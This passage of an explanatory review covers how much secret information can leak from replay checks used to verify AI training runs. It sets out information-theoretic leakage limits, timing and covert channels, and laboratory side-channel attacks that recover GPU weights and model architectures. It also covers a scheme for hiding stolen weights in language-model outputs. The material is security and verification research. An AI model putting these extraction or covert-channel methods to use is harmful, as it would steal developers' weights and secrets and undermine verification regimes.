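# Information leakage from replay equipment and verdicts when AI training runs are verified

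## What a replay check is and where information can escape

A replay check tests whether an AI developer trained a model in the way it declared. The developer keeps records during training, and someone later repeats a few short stretches of the run from those records and compares the results with the recorded ones. Researchers have proposed such checks for regulators and, more ambitiously, for treaties between states that do not trust each other. The inspecting side would learn that the declaration was true and, ideally, nothing else. But the model, its data and its code must all be loaded onto the machine that repeats the training, and computers leak information about what they are computing. A developer can agree to such checks only if little enough of that information escapes.

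### Why anyone would repeat part of a training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, called the two parties the Prover and the Verifier, and later work has kept those names. The Prover is the party whose training run is inspected and whose secrets could leak. The Verifier checks the run and might try to learn more than the two sides agreed. The Verifier may be a regulator inspecting a domestic company, or a government inspecting another country's laboratories. Under a treaty between the United States and China, each country would be both Prover and Verifier.

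According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), states may refuse to limit their own AI work if they cannot check that others are doing the same. A rule might depend on the total computation used to produce a model, on whether its training text contained code for cyber-attacks, or on how much of the training used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). None of this is visible from outside the building, because permitted and forbidden runs use the same chips. Measuring power use is not enough either. The analysis in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) has to assume that the declared work ran, and leaves the proof of that to re-execution and related methods. According to *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking outsourced training, watermarks and similar traces in the finished model can show that certain data went into it,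 but not that the provider followed the declared process.

A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a computation ran correctly without disclosing its private inputs, so it would verify training without a replay. The obstacle is the computing time needed to produce one. Cankaya's 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. Even a short stretch of training involves many forward and backward passes.

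### One check, step by step

Shavit walks through a check on training in detail. Cankaya's account follows a request to a finished model instead, but has the same skeleton.

1. The Prover saves a transcript of the run: the settings and code, the training data in the order the model saw it, and copies of the weights at intervals. The Verifier receives only cryptographic hashes of these files. A hash is a short string computed from a file. A changed file gives a different string, and nobody can work back from the string to a file they could not have guessed. The hashes are therefore a commitment: they fix the record in advance without showing it. (A short list of settings is guessable, so the Prover would need to mix in random padding before hashing it.)
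2. The Verifier picks segments, at random in the simplest scheme. A segment is the stretch of training between two saved states, W and W⁺, that lie a known number of updates apart.
3. The Prover loads the real weights, data and settings for those segments into the replay cluster, which has no outside connection and no lasting storage. The cluster hashes what it receives and checks the hashes against the commitments.
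4. Starting from W, the cluster repeats the updates on the recorded data and arrives at its own version of the end state, W′.
5. The cluster compares W′ with the recorded W⁺. Two honest runs can differ in their last digits because of rounding, so the comparison asks only that the distance ‖W⁺ − W′‖ stay below a small threshold ε. That distance is the error magnitude, and the rule is a tolerance test.
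6. The cluster releases a verdict, "passed" or "failed". A failure sets off an investigation.

In Cankaya's version, the check can also end with no output from the room. This happens when the machines inside disagree with one another, and the missing result triggers an investigation.

Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original. Checking a random sample of segments takes far less, and the chance of catching a false one does not depend on the size of the run. If a fraction p of the segments is false, and every check on a false segment exposes it, then n random checks catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. By Cankaya's figures, 1,000 checks expose a Prover who misreports 1% of the record with a probability of 99.996%, and one who misreports 0.1% with a probability of 63%. The assumption that every check on a false segment exposes it may not always hold. Shavit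 points to published attacks in which researchers forged transcripts that passed the original version of the test.

The running example is a Prover whose model has a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each, which makes eight trillion bits, or one terabyte. The Verifier samples 1,000 segments and receives a verdict on each. Sampling more segments improves detection but can increase leakage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,200 checks for a 96% chance of catching misreporting of 0.1%. That many checks would release more than three times as many verdicts as in the running example.

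Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe much the same procedure for a data centre that both sides trust, which would ideally report only whether the declaration is correct. They call this zero-knowledge in principle but acknowledge that practice may differ. In November 2024 they estimated that partial re-running needed another one to five years of development, and they rated its feasibility as medium.

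### What each side fears

The Verifier worries that the Prover will forge a transcript, supply a replay machine that reports "passed" whatever it receives, or explain away a real violation as a technical fault. The Prover worries about theft. Cankaya assumes a worst case in which each party is a government acting together with all its domestic companies, and the Verifier's coalition is trying to steal weights, code and training data. Neither side wants to be caught cheating, but either may still try an attack that leaves no trace.

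The secrets differ enormously in size, and this matters more than it may seem.

- The weights are the bulkiest. In the running example they fill the whole terabyte.
- Training data is bulky too, but a single customer's record within it may be sensitive on its own.
- Hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and algorithms can be tiny. A training method that took a year to find might fit on a page. RAND, an American research organisation, has a separate report on securing such "algorithmic insights", which stresses how many of the ways to lose them run through people.
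- Facts about the hardware come along with the rest. To reproduce a model's arithmetic exactly, Cankaya would have the Prover supply the chip model, the way the work was split across chips, the software versions and any custom code.

A leak so slow that it would take centuries to transmit a model's weights could transmit a page of training settings in under a minute. A limit on leakage that protects the weights may therefore give the training recipe no protection. Scher and Thiergart expect that in some futures code and weights would be among a government's most sensitive information, as sensitive as the location of its nuclear weapons.

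### The ways out

An experiment by Wolf, Larson and Thornton shows the difference between a side channel and a covert channel, which the literature often blurs. They recorded the power signal of a rack of business servers and found that its fluctuations tracked the load on a virtual machine, a simulated computer hosted on one of those servers. This is a side channel, an unintended physical or timing effect that carries information about a computation. They then showed how a malicious insider could use the same fluctuations to send data out, which makes them a covert channel, a route by which someone deliberately transmits information they have no permission to transmit.

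The same wire can leak very different amounts of information, depending on the machine and its software. A machine that isn't meant to leak emits signals only as a by-product of its operation, and an eavesdropper has to reconstruct the secret from them. A machine built to leak can encode the secret so that it is easy to receive. Ordinary hardware running malicious software falls somewhere in between. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), MIRI's survey of physical leaks, gives rates over power lines of about one kilobit per second for an attack using software alone and several megabits per second for hidden transmitting hardware.

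That survey uses "side channel" for both kinds of leak. Its attacker is the Prover, smuggling the results of forbidden work out of its own data centre, and the survey treats a leak of a few kilobits per second as tolerable in that case. The same physics applies in a replay room, where the Verifier is the one trying to get information out, but that tolerance no longer holds. Cankaya warns that even a leak of fewer than ten bits can matter where the Verifier's own programmable devices handle the weights and data.

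Physical emissions are the most familiar way for information to escape. The survey lists radio waves, light, sound in the air, vibration through racks and floors, signals in the power cables and cooling water, concealed optical fibre, and a person with a flash drive. Information can also escape through timing and memory traffic. The duration of a step, or the pattern in which a program reads memory, can depend on the data, and other software on the same machine may be able to observe it. Chips with built-in protection for confidential work do not fully prevent this, so *OVIG* describes them as an important but incomplete safeguard. The time at which a verdict leaves the room can also carry a message.

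Information can also escape through the output that the parties agreed to release. If the Verifier receives the log of the tolerance test, it learns a number for each segment, although a yes or no would be enough, and that number depends on the weights, the data and the hardware. Shavit's scheme may require a similar disclosure before the replay, because the Verifier may need the distances between successive saved states to choose which segments to examine. A zero-knowledge proof could confirm that a stated distance is true, but the Verifier would still know the distance.

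A bare verdict is mostly much safer, because 1,000 pass-or-fail answers hold at most 1,000 bits, while the model holds eight trillion. But the question determines what those bits reveal. After a successful replay, Shavit's proposal lets the Verifier run further programs on the transcript to test whether it complies with the rules, and Scher and Thiergart think a trusted data centre could confirm practically any property of the workload. If the Prover does not vet those programs, a one-bit answer could instead be about a line of code or a digit of the weights. Cankaya notes that a device can also leak one bit to the Verifier each time it breaks down on purpose.

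The information in these answers adds up over 1,000 segments and then over further audits, even if no single answer is alarming. A Verifier who can use earlier answers to choose later questions will also waste fewer questions. The natural remedy is a leakage budget, an agreed limit on the number of bits that may escape over a given period. Cankaya wants one for faults, but leaves open whether any budget for failures and retries would be acceptable and, if so, how large it could be.

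Nobody appears to have measured leakage from a replay of a frontier training run, so estimates for each way information can escape have to come from other systems. How well those estimates transfer depends a good deal on who supplied the replay machine.

### Whose machine does the replaying

Shavit, like Scher and Thiergart, assumes a cluster that both parties trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Cankaya argues that the field should largely give up on such a cluster for rival states, because nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. If Cankaya is right, any machine powerful enough to repeat a training segment will in effect belong to one side.

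In Verifier-trusted replay, the Verifier has built or vetted the hardware, so it can trust the results. But the Prover must load its unencrypted weights onto a device that its adversary built or vetted. Every path by which information can leave the device therefore matters. Covert channels are the greatest concern, because the device may contain a transmitter, or software that signals through the timing of its answers or through deliberate failures.

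Prover-trusted replay reverses this. The Prover has no reason to make its own machine signal to the Verifier, so covert channels are largely eliminated unless somebody tampered with the chips before delivery. The remaining leakage is passive. The Verifier's inspectors or sensors might pick up emissions nearby, and the Verifier also learns whatever the error magnitudes and verdicts reveal. The drawback for the Verifier is that it can check commitments to the inputs and outputs but cannot be sure which program ran in between.

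Cankaya's partial solution is to hide the recorded result from the machine that does the heavy computing, so that the machine cannot copy it. A small device that the Verifier trusts compares the recorded and recomputed results. This device is the Verifier's trusted computing base, meaning the hardware and software a party must trust for its guarantee to hold. It is far simpler than an AI chip and so easier to inspect, but it puts a piece of the Verifier's equipment back beside the secrets.

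The full proposal goes further. It would use at least three small clusters inside the Prover's data centre, including one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. The clusters would be cut off from outside networks, each would repeat the work, and they would release a result only if they agreed. This is one form of sealed replay facility, an isolated room or cluster that takes in secret records and lets out only an agreed output. From the Prover's point of view, it counts as Verifier-trusted replay because the Verifier chose at least one of the machines, and that machine reads everything.

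## What theory says about how much can leak

Information theory limits how much information can leave a replay room, whoever supplied the machine inside. For physical signals, such as radio waves or ripples on a power cable, the limit depends on how fast the signal can change and how much noise surrounds it. For verdicts, it depends only on the number of possible verdicts. Both limits are measured in bits. One bit can distinguish between two possibilities, and n bits can distinguish among 2ⁿ.

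### What a physical signal can carry

Shannon (1949), in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, measured a channel by the number of signals a receiver can reliably tell apart. If a sender can choose among M such signals in T seconds, the channel carries log₂ M bits in that time. The channel's capacity is the limit of (log₂ M)/T as T grows.

Two things keep M down. A signal with no frequencies above B hertz can change only so fast, and Shannon proved that 2B measurements per second describe it completely. Noise then blurs each measurement, so the receiver can distinguish only a limited number of levels. Together these give the formula that engineers call the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

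C = B log₂(1 + SNR)

C is the capacity in bits per second. B is the bandwidth, the width in hertz of the frequency range the signal can use. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the signal power at the receiver divided by the noise power there.

In a band 1,000 hertz wide, a signal as strong as the noise can carry 1,000 bits per second. A signal a million times stronger than the noise can carry only about 20,000, and one with a hundredth of the noise's power can still carry about 14. Shielding and jamming both lower the signal-to-noise ratio, so they slow a leak but never stop it completely.

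The formula gives the highest rate any encoding could achieve against random noise spread evenly over the band. A machine built to leak can get fairly close to that rate, while accidental emissions should fall well short of it.

### What the verdicts can carry

An output with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits, whatever happened inside the room. In the running example, 1,000 pass-or-fail verdicts form one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so they carry at most 1,000 bits. If "no result" is a third answer, each verdict can carry up to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, which raises the limit to about 1,585 bits. A single pass-or-fail verdict on the whole run carries at most one bit.

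Honest verdicts usually carry less, because the Verifier learns little from a predictable answer. The average information in an answer is its entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible values, where p is the probability of each. If honest segments fail independently 1% of the time, each verdict has an entropy of about 0.081 bits, and 1,000 verdicts carry about 81 bits. Around ten of the 1,000 segments will fail, and nearly all of the information is in which ones fail rather than how many.

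Such verdicts leak at most 81 bits on average, and those bits may not be about the model. Lecture slides from Aarhus University (2025) define leakage as the initial uncertainty about a secret minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing the output. If the secret completely determines the output, the leakage equals the output's entropy. If random hardware faults cause the failures, the Verifier learns about the faults and nothing about the weights.

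This figure assumes that nobody causes failures on purpose. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, analysed a database in which several users vote on each update and a single objection blocks it. A user with access to secrets can signal a 1 by objecting and a 0 by agreeing, although honest objections from other users turn some 0s into 1s. A replay machine that can be made to fail on purpose creates the same kind of channel. If accidental failures, at a rate of 1%, are the only noise, the standard formula for this channel gives about 0.96 bits per verdict, or 960 bits over the 1,000 segments.

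Combining all the segment results into one verdict avoids most of this leakage, but the verdict would have to tolerate some failures. If honest segments fail 1% of the time, all 1,000 would pass in only about one in 23,000 audits. A Prover could then hide a few false segments among the tolerated failures.

### The time of release

If the Verifier can see when a verdict arrives, the arrival time can leak information in addition to the verdict itself. Suppose that a replay may finish at any moment within an hour and the Verifier records the arrival to the nearest second. The 3,600 possible arrival times can carry nearly 12 bits, compared with one bit for the verdict. With a clock accurate to a millisecond, the arrival time can carry almost 22 bits. Over 1,000 segments, the timing could then carry about 22,000 bits, even though the verdicts themselves stay within their limit of 1,000. Zhang,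 Askarov and Myers point out in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* that the time of an output can in principle encode an unbounded amount of information.

The simplest remedy is a fixed release time. If the room releases all 1,000 verdicts at noon on an agreed day, their timing leaks no information. A replay that misses the deadline becomes a "no result", which the limit of 1,585 bits already includes. The drawback is that everyone has to wait for the slowest honest replay.

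For systems that can't wait that long, Askarov, Zhang and Myers proposed a timing mitigator in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (2010). This component wraps around a system and delays its outputs. They showed that such mitigators can meet any chosen limit on timing leakage, with some loss of performance.

The later version by Zhang and colleagues is for systems that answer requests. The mitigator predicts how long each answer will take and holds an early answer until the predicted time. While the predictions hold, an observer learns only how many answers there were. A late answer reveals something more, and the mitigator then switches to a slower schedule, for instance by doubling its predicted time. After a few doublings, the prediction exceeds the longest time any answer could take, so late answers are rare.

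For M requests of a single kind, their limit comes to

log₂(M + 1) × (log₂(T + 1) + 1) bits,

where T is the longest possible running time, measured in units of the first prediction. The first factor is roughly the number of bits needed to say at which request a miss occurred, and the second counts the schedules that the mitigator might go through. For 1,000 replays with a first prediction of one hour and a maximum of one day, the limit is about 56 bits.

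Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a real web page that needed 49 requests to load. One setting kept the limit on leakage below 850 bits for 100,000 requests and made the page about 30% slower, while the most restrictive setting nearly tripled the loading time. Someone browsing the web notices a half-second delay, but a Verifier usually loses very little if the verdict from a replay arrives a day late, so a simple deadline is often enough.

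Neither method covers software that shares the replay machine and can observe the computation from inside. Cock, Ge and colleagues collected 2,000 hours of timing observations on seL4, an operating-system kernel formally proved correct. They wrote that designers of such kernels can prove that no leaks occur through stored data, but that timing leaks are still beyond formal analysis and have to be measured.

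### Average leakage and the chance of a correct guess

The 81-bit figure is an average, and an average is a poor guide when a single output could reveal the whole secret. Researchers in quantitative information flow, the field that measures how much a program's visible output reveals about its secret inputs, have long disagreed about using averages.

*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) discusses an example, credited to the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, in which two programs handle a random 80-bit secret. Program A prints the whole secret if it is a multiple of eight and otherwise prints the number 1. Program B always prints the first 11 bits. A leaks slightly less than B on average, about 10.2 bits compared with 11, but it reveals the entire secret one time in eight. B leaves 69 bits unknown, so an attacker who has seen its output will guess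 the secret correctly about once in 590 billion billion tries. In a replay room, the counterpart of program A would be an error log that is normally empty but sometimes includes a block of weights after a crash.

Issa and colleagues prefer maximal leakage, which measures how much seeing the output can improve the chance of guessing a secret, for whichever secret gives the largest improvement. A leak of ℓ bits multiplies the probability of a correct guess by at most 2^ℓ. On this measure, A leaks about 77 bits and B still leaks 11. The result stays the same if the attacker decides what to guess only after seeing the output, makes several guesses, or needs only an approximate guess.

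The limit of log₂ k bits also holds on this stricter measure, so one pass-or-fail verdict can at most double the chance of guessing any secret. The figure of 81 bits does not hold, because maximal leakage depends on which outputs are possible and ignores how rare they are when the secret determines the output. In the worst case, 1,000 verdicts therefore count as 1,000 bits, or 1,585 if "no result" is allowed, and a cautious Prover would use that number in a leakage budget.

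Even a limit of 1,000 bits could let the smallest secrets leak in full. For example, if a training recipe comes down to 30 settings with ten plausible values each, there are 10³⁰ combinations, and about 100 bits are enough to identify the right one.

Physical channels have a similar problem, because capacity describes long messages that arrive reliably. Moskowitz and Kang constructed a channel on which each bit takes twice as long to send as the one before. Its rate falls towards zero as the message grows, so its capacity is zero, yet it delivers a four-bit message without error in 15 units of time. They also mention a channel that sends 100 bits at once and then only noise. Its capacity is also zero, but it could have delivered all 30 settings.

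A "small message criterion" states how long a leaked message may be, in how much time it may leak and with what accuracy. For a replay, a limit in bits per second therefore isn't enough. The parties would also need to limit the total leaked in each audit.

### Many looks at one secret

Leakage accumulates when several outputs depend on the same secret, but the total is not always the sum of what each output leaks. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) derives upper and lower bounds on the combined leakage of channels that carry separate secrets, but only an upper bound for channels that share a secret. A second output may repeat the first and add nothing. Adding up the limits for all the verdicts is therefore cautious, and the true total may be much smaller.

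Repetition can also make a very noisy signal readable. Suppose an emission reveals one bit of a secret, but noise flips it 49 times out of 100. A single observation raises the chance of guessing the bit from 50% to only 51%. If the same bit recurs in 10,000 replays with independent noise each time, a majority vote gets it right about 98% of the time. A Prover thus has a reason to limit how often anyone may replay the same segment, even if each replay seems harmless.

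A Verifier who chooses each question after seeing the previous answer can learn even more. In *An information-theoretic model for adaptive side-channel attacks* (2007), Köpf and Basin represent such an attacker by a strategy, which is a plan for what to measure after each possible result. They calculate how much uncertainty about the secret remains after a given number of measurements, and apply the method to timing and power attacks on cryptographic hardware.

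Suppose a setting has 1,024 possible values and the Verifier may ask only whether it exceeds some threshold. If the Verifier can choose each question after seeing the previous answer, it can find the value in ten questions by halving the range each time. If it has to submit all the questions in advance, it needs 1,023 to be certain of the answer, one for each gap between neighbouring values. The ten answers still carry only ten bits, so choosing the questions well lets the Verifier use its whole allowance but does not increase it.

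Boreale and Pampaloni's *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* proves more generally that adaptive and non-adaptive attackers can extract the same maximum amount of information if they can ask enough questions. That maximum depends only on which secrets the permitted questions can tell apart. The non-adaptive attacker may need up to *n* times as many questions, where *n* is the number of different questions available. The model assumes the system keeps no memory between questions, so each answer depends only on the secret, the question and chance.

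For replay, the result is a reason to limit the Verifier to a short, fixed list of questions. If no question on the list can distinguish one learning rate from another, no sequence of audits will reveal the learning rate through the answers. But if the Verifier may run any program on the transcript, there are so many possible questions that the theorem gives no useful assurance.

### How long each secret takes to send

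The shortest time in which a secret could leak is its size divided by the rate of the leak. The last column below gives the smallest number of audits that could reveal the secret through verdicts alone, at 1,000 pass-or-fail verdicts per audit.

| Secret | Size in bits | At 1 bit per second | At 1 kilobit per second | At 1 megabit per second | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter model, 8 bits each | 8 trillion | 250,000 years | 250 years | 93 days | 8 billion |
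| 70-billion-parameter model, 8 bits each | 560 billion | 18,000 years | 18 years | 6.5 days | 560 million |
| Training recipe of 10 kilobytes | 80,000 | 22 hours | 80 seconds | 0.08 seconds | 80 |
| Customer record of 1 kilobyte | 8,000 | 2.2 hours | 8 seconds | 0.008 seconds | 8 |
| Thirty training settings | about 100 | 100 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 0.0001 seconds | 1 |
| Answer to one yes-or-no question | 1 | 1 second | 1 millisecond | 1 microsecond | 1 |

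The audit counts hold only if every verdict gives a full, well-chosen bit about the secret, which requires either unrestricted questions or a machine that fails on command. Verdicts on randomly chosen segments of an honest run would be far less useful to a thief.

The closest case worked out for AI systems involves finished models rather than training. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers a thief who controls the server running a language model and hides the model's weights in ordinary replies to users. The model chooses each word by combining calculated probabilities with random numbers, so a checker that knows the seed of those numbers can repeat the calculation and see which words an honest server would have produced. Small numerical differences leave a few choices open, and the thief can hide data only in those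 choices.

On a 30-billion-parameter model, the check cut the information that a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Rinberg and colleagues argue that a leak lasting days or weeks gives security staff time to respond, and that a model stolen over months or years may have lost its value by the time the theft is complete.

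Leakage at the same rate is a much greater threat to small secrets. Half a percent of a terabyte a day is about 460 kilobits per second, enough to send the ten-kilobyte recipe in less than a fifth of a second. A replay room that releases only verdicts produces far less output in which data could be hidden.

These calculations don't measure how much a leaked bit is worth. A thousand bits could encode 125 of the model's trillion parameters, which are worth nothing on their own, or every setting used to train it. To judge whether a leakage budget is acceptable, a Prover has to first list its secrets, and the answer will usually depend on the shortest valuable one.

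### Channels missing from the list

The limits also cover only the channels included in the analysis, so even an exact limit on what the verdicts can leak does not limit the total leakage. For example, an unnoticed emission carrying one kilobit per second would leak 3.6 million bits during an hour-long replay, 3,600 times as many as 1,000 pass-or-fail verdicts could carry.

MIRI's survey of physical leaks argues that there are finitely many independent physical channels and that defenders can cover them all, though it acknowledges that this is a strong claim and invites readers to challenge the list. It leaves out magnetic, thermal, radioactive and gravitational-wave signals because their low frequencies limit how fast they can carry data. That is reasonable for the survey's own problem, where a slow leak does little harm. It is harder to defend in a replay room, where a heat signal carrying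 one bit per second would leak the training recipe in less than a day.

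## Laboratory measurements of power use and electromagnetic emissions

Researchers have measured in some detail how AI hardware leaks information through its power use and electromagnetic emissions, mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. How much leaks depends heavily on the type of information. Using a three-dollar sensor, researchers have worked out a model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers) from a single run. By contrast, the main attacks on weights took up to 20 million runs and recovered fewer than 10,000 weights.

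### Why the signal depends on the data

A chip computes by switching transistors, and every switch moves a little electric charge. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* starts from the standard formula for a chip's power:

P = αCV²f + P₀

C is the total capacitance of the circuits, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency, and P₀ the power the chip draws even when nothing switches. α, the share of the circuitry that switches in a given clock cycle, is the term that matters to an attacker because it depends on the numbers in the calculation. If a register (a small store inside the chip) holds 0011 and then 0110, two bits flip, whereas none flip if it holds 0011 twice in a row. The changing current also produces a changing magnetic field, so a sensor can pick up the pattern without touching the wire.

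The effect is large even on data-centre chips. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) ran the same matrix multiplication on an NVIDIA A100 with different numbers in the matrices, and the power varied by up to 67%. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites later tests on the A100 and three other GPU models in which the values changed the power by nearly 40%. In the main A100 tests, the running time stayed the same. These tests compare very different sets of numbers, such as constant and random ones, so they do not show that a sensor could tell two trained models apart.

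To recover a single weight, an attacker has to separate its effect from everything else the chip is doing. The usual method is correlation analysis. A layer of a neural network multiplies inputs by weights and adds each product to a running total:

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ

If the attacker knows the previous total sⱼ₋₁ and the input xⱼ, they can try every plausible value of the weight wⱼ. For each guess, they calculate how many bits would flip when the new total overwrites the old one. Over many different inputs, the bit counts from the right guess track the measured signal more closely than those from most wrong guesses. The attacker keeps the guess with the highest correlation and moves on to the next weight.

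Each recording of a run is called a trace. In a single trace, the signal from one weight is usually far weaker than the noise. Averaging traces reduces random noise by a factor of the square root of the number of traces, so a correlation ten times weaker takes about a hundred times as many traces to detect.

### Attacks on the weights

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) reported the first recovery of weights from a GPU by physical measurement, using two small GPUs made for devices such as cameras and drones. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Tensor Cores, the specialised matrix-multiplication units that large models rely on. It also describes tests with an antenna up to a metre from a desktop GPU.

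| | BarraCUDA, older chip | BarraCUDA, newer chip | Kraken, close range | Kraken, at a distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano | Jetson Orin Nano | RTX 4090 |
| Network | EfficientNet-B0, for images | EfficientNet-B0 | Two-layer image network | Llama 3.2 1B, a language model |
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer | 8-bit integer | 16-bit floating point |
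| Sensor | Beside the chip, heat sink removed | Beside the chip, heat sink removed | Directly over the bare chip | Antenna at 25 cm, and at 100 cm behind glass |
| Traces | Up to 20 million | Up to 3 million | 100,000 or 300,000 on average (the paper gives both) | 2 million at 100 cm |
| Recovered | 9,564 parameters from two layers | 316 parameters from one layer | All 288 weights of one layer | One weight exactly, two approximately ranked |
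| Known beforehand | Architecture and inputs | Architecture; attacker chose some inputs | Architecture; attacker chose the inputs | Architecture, inputs and the seven preceding weights |

Kraken needed fewer traces at close range because it used the chip's parallelism. A GPU runs its calculations in groups of 32 threads, and many threads in a group apply the same weight to different inputs at the same time. BarraCUDA predicted the power use of one thread and treated the others as noise, whereas Kraken predicted the combined power use of all the threads sharing the weight. Horvath and colleagues also combined measurements from three moments when the chip used the same weight, which let them recover one weight from little more than 10,000 traces.

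The long-range result is quite limited. The attack was given the seven preceding weights and ranked 5,106 candidates for each target weight. The correct candidate came first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. Horvath and colleagues describe the attack as a proof of concept that isn't yet practical.

Computing time is a further obstacle. In the BarraCUDA experiments, Horvath and colleagues spent ten days collecting traces from the older chip, then needed about six minutes of computing per weight. The 8-bit weights on the newer chip took five minutes each. At that rate, the trillion weights in the running example would take about 9.5 million years. The work divides easily among processors, so a thief with a million of them might finish in about ten years, if the necessary traces existed. Horvath and colleagues thought they lacked the resources to extract even their much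 smaller network in full, but that a state or a large company would have them.

They also expected that deeper layers would need no more traces than the first ones. A later study, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with BarraCUDA, contradicts this. In its simulations, an attacker who received the leaked signal without noise needed fewer than ten traces to recover a key of AES, a standard encryption method. For an eight-layer image network, 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight exactly.

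One cause is rounding. Two neighbouring values of a weight often give the same total once the chip has rounded it, so no measurement of that total can separate them. The other is that a neural network discards information as it works, so the inputs to its later layers vary less and give the attacker fewer distinct cases to compare. Mistakes in the earlier weights also carry forward, because the attacker needs those weights to calculate the inputs to later layers.

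A thief may only need a copy that works about as well as the original, which is far easier to get than an exact one. In the same noise-free simulation, Qaiss and colleagues needed 5,000 traces for a working copy of the eight-layer network and 20,000 for one with 11 layers. For a network with 21 layers, 200,000 traces were not enough. With realistic noise, even the first layer of a model took more than ten million traces. Better attacks will presumably need fewer, but the growth with depth is a serious obstacle to stealing a large language model, which may have a hundred layers or more.

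An attacker who can practise on an identical machine has an advantage. *Guess My Weight* (2026) describes a profiled attack, in which the attacker first records traces from a similar device with known weights and learns how each value affects them. In the setting tested, the attack then recovered a 32-bit weight with a few hundred more traces. A Verifier that supplied the replay machine could do this profiling at leisure, on the same hardware that will later hold the secrets.

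### Attacks on the architecture

Qaiss and colleagues summarise a 2024 systematic review of physical attacks on neural networks, which found the same imbalance between weights and architecture. Researchers have recovered layer types, layer sizes and whole architectures from many kinds of chip. Their results on weights are mostly limited to the early layers of small models, and most of the attacks rely on detailed knowledge of the hardware or software.

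The clearest example on GPUs is *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2021). The researchers placed a three-dollar magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a GPU's power cable and took 47,000 readings per second. Each operation in a network produces its own pattern of current, and the current drops sharply between operations. A classifier trained on such signals identified the operations with about 97% accuracy, and a second stage estimated the size of each layer. From one recording of each network, the researchers reconstructed the exact sequence of operations in 40 of 64 test networks.

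The attacker had to know the size of the inputs, but not their values, and needed a GPU of the same model to train the classifier. When the training signals came only from other GPU models, accuracy ranged from 61% to 94%. A Verifier would rarely have this problem, because exact replay already requires the Prover to disclose the chip model.

The cable signal depended on the type of operation, not the numbers involved, so Maia and colleagues could not recover the weights from it. They tested the method only on finished models, not during training. They expected it to extend to training if an attacker could isolate the forward passes, and thought the many repeated steps might improve its accuracy.

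Later work has covered more hardware, but some of these limits remain. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) distinguished 15 image networks from one electromagnetic trace each, but the attacker knew the target was one of the 15. The survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes an attack that distinguished model families and variants from the power traces of GPUs in private and cloud data centres. Kraken's antenna could also detect how many words or word-parts a language model generated, and larger batches of requests visibly lengthened each step.

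A model's architecture takes far fewer bits to describe than its weights, so a single replay with a sensor near one chip could reveal much of it. If the Prover has already declared the architecture, this leak gives away nothing new.

### Data-centre chips and training runs

The measurements closest to a replay come from research on using power for verification. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) recorded the current drawn by an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, ten million times per second with a coil around its supply cables. The recordings cover 17 models, each running as a finished model and in three kinds of training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, report that such a probe can distinguish training from other work with 97% accuracy.

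Differences between kinds of training are visible from outside a modern chip. In a replay, these differences matter because they can tell the Verifier more than that the machine is training a model, which it already knows. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests on servers with H100 chips in which a larger training batch significantly changed power and energy use. A Prover may want to keep its batch size secret.

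Power use during a training run also rises and falls in a regular cycle, because in each step the chips first calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power. A cycle typically takes about a second, but its length depends on the size of the model, the batch size, the hardware and how the Prover has divided the work among chips. Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power use of a whole data centre and found that a meter taking only two readings per second could detect the cycle in at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

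The rhythm reveals only a little about the recipe. Kimpson and colleagues assume a rhythm of 0.5 to 1.5 cycles per second, and five minutes of readings can separate frequencies about 0.003 cycles per second apart. That gives about 300 distinguishable values, or about eight bits of information, and fewer if the rhythm drifts. The rhythm also depends on several settings at once, but a Verifier who knows most of them could use it to narrow down the remaining one.

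In the simulations, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the detector. A Prover can't vary the work this way in a replay, because it has to repeat the recorded steps. But unlike in a secret training run, it doesn't need to hide that it is training, and adding idle time between steps may be enough to disguise how long each step really takes.

### Why a poor audit tool can still leak secrets

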